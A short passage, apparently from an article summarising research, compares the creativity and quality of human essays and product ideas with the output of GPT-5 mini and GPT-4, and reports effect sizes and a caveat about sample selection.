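Moon and colleagues then checked whether people's answers were worse in the regions that GPT-5 mini rarely reached. These answers were as good or better on nine measures, including originality, the quality of the advice and the essay writers' later grades. Essays further from the model's scored higher for creativity, with a standardised slope of .33, but the link with college grades was only .05. The essays came only from students who had been admitted and enrolled, so the sample would not include unusual essays that failed, and the result for essays may be too favourable.

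For product ideas, by contrast, Terwiesch and colleagues found that people were less interested in buying a student's idea the further it was from the nearest GPT-4 idea. Purchase intent was about three points lower for each additional .1 of semantic distance, and the more distant ideas weren't rated as more novel. A company choosing what to sell would probably have lost little by missing most of the ideas GPT-4 didn't produce, although an average doesn't rule out a few excellent ones.
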